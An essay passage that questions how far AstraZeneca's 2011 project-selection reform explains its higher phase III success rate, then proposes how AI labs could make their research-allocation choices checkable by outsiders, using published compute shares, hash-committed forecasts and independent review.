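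In 2011 AstraZeneca began choosing projects by asking whether each had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Senchaudhuri reports in *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* that the company also cut the number of discovery programmes it started, from 287 between 2005 and 2010 to 76 between 2012 and 2016. The share of candidate drugs that got through phase III rose from 4% in the earlier period to 19% in the later one.

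AstraZeneca changed many things at once, so the figures can't show whether the new method caused the nearly fivefold improvement. *Six decades of evidence* lists changes to target validation, modelling, patient selection and safety assessment, any of which could have helped. AstraZeneca employees who also held shares in the company did the analysis.

The rest of the industry was improving too. *Trends in clinical success rates* (Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, 2016) found that the chance of a drug getting from phase I to launch rose from 7.5% in 2008–2011 to 11.6% in 2012–2014, as companies cut weak projects. AstraZeneca had also started from an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely even without a new method. Success rates can also change quickly. Pfizer reported a rise from 9% to 21% in a single year, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success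 rate*.

The timing also limits how much the new method can have contributed. Clinical development usually takes eight to ten years, so most drugs that finished phase III by 2016 must have entered trials before the 2011 change. Better decisions about which of them to continue may have helped, but the new method can't have been used to choose them for trials.

A company can also raise its success rate by attempting fewer programmes. If the same share of discovery programmes produced a candidate drug in both periods, 76 programmes at 19% would yield only about a quarter more successes than 287 at 4%, despite the roughly fivefold rise in the success rate. That would still be a good result, since the company probably spent less on failures. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that AstraZeneca's data cover well-established targets, and that new biology would be a better test.

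The success rate also doesn't measure what the successes were worth. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts approvals at 18 companies from 2006 to 2022. AstraZeneca's rate was 13.2%, slightly below the average of 14.3%, though a single figure for the whole period can't show whether its rate improved. AbbVie had the lowest rate, 8.1%, but it also had Humira, which earned almost $200 billion over two decades. An AI lab could similarly be right to make bets that mostly fail if one of them produces an advance as valuable as reasoning models.

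The review is still a better source than most accounts of AI labs, because it covered failed projects as well as successful ones and examined the reasons for their outcomes. Hindsight may have shaped some of those reasons. In 40% of the projects that closed because the drug didn't work, teams reported that they had lacked a good animal model or clear evidence linking the target to the disease. If they said so only after the failure, they may have remembered more doubt than they had felt. A written forecast from the start of each project would have shown how much doubt they had at the time.

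### What outsiders would need from a lab

Outsiders would need to know how an AI lab divided its resources before they could judge its choices. A lab could publish the share of research compute and staff that went to coding, science, writing, video and safety, and list work on the shared base model separately. Even yearly figures would provide details missing from Chen's statement about "foundational research", such as how much OpenAI spends on anything other than language models.

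Judging an allocation choice fairly also requires the lab's forecasts, including those for the options it rejected. Labs have good reasons to keep these forecasts secret at the time, but they can commit to them without revealing them. A standard program can turn a document into a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single word. The lab publishes the hash on the day of the decision and the document two years later, and anyone can check that the two match.

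Even with a hash, a lab could record both an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the lab would have to number its records and eventually publish all of them, including those for projects it cancelled after a small test. It would also have to fix the review dates in advance, for example at six, 12 and 24 months, so that its managers couldn't delay a review until a good quarter.

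The lab would need to keep measuring the abilities it puts less effort into, using the same methods each time. A yearly comparison of each new model's prose with that of the same older model, with enough readers to detect a small decline, would have given outsiders much more information about GPT-5.2 than the complaints or Altman's apology did.

Some evidence, such as the results of unreleased models, would remain too sensitive to publish. Independent reviewers could examine it inside the lab, as METR did at Anthropic, and say whether the records were complete and the forecasts reasonable. They would learn most if they read the records before seeing the results.

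A lab could delay publishing a review of its allocation choices until the details were of little use to competitors. AstraZeneca finished its review in 2011 and published it in 2014. At an AI lab, a three-year delay would span several generations of models.
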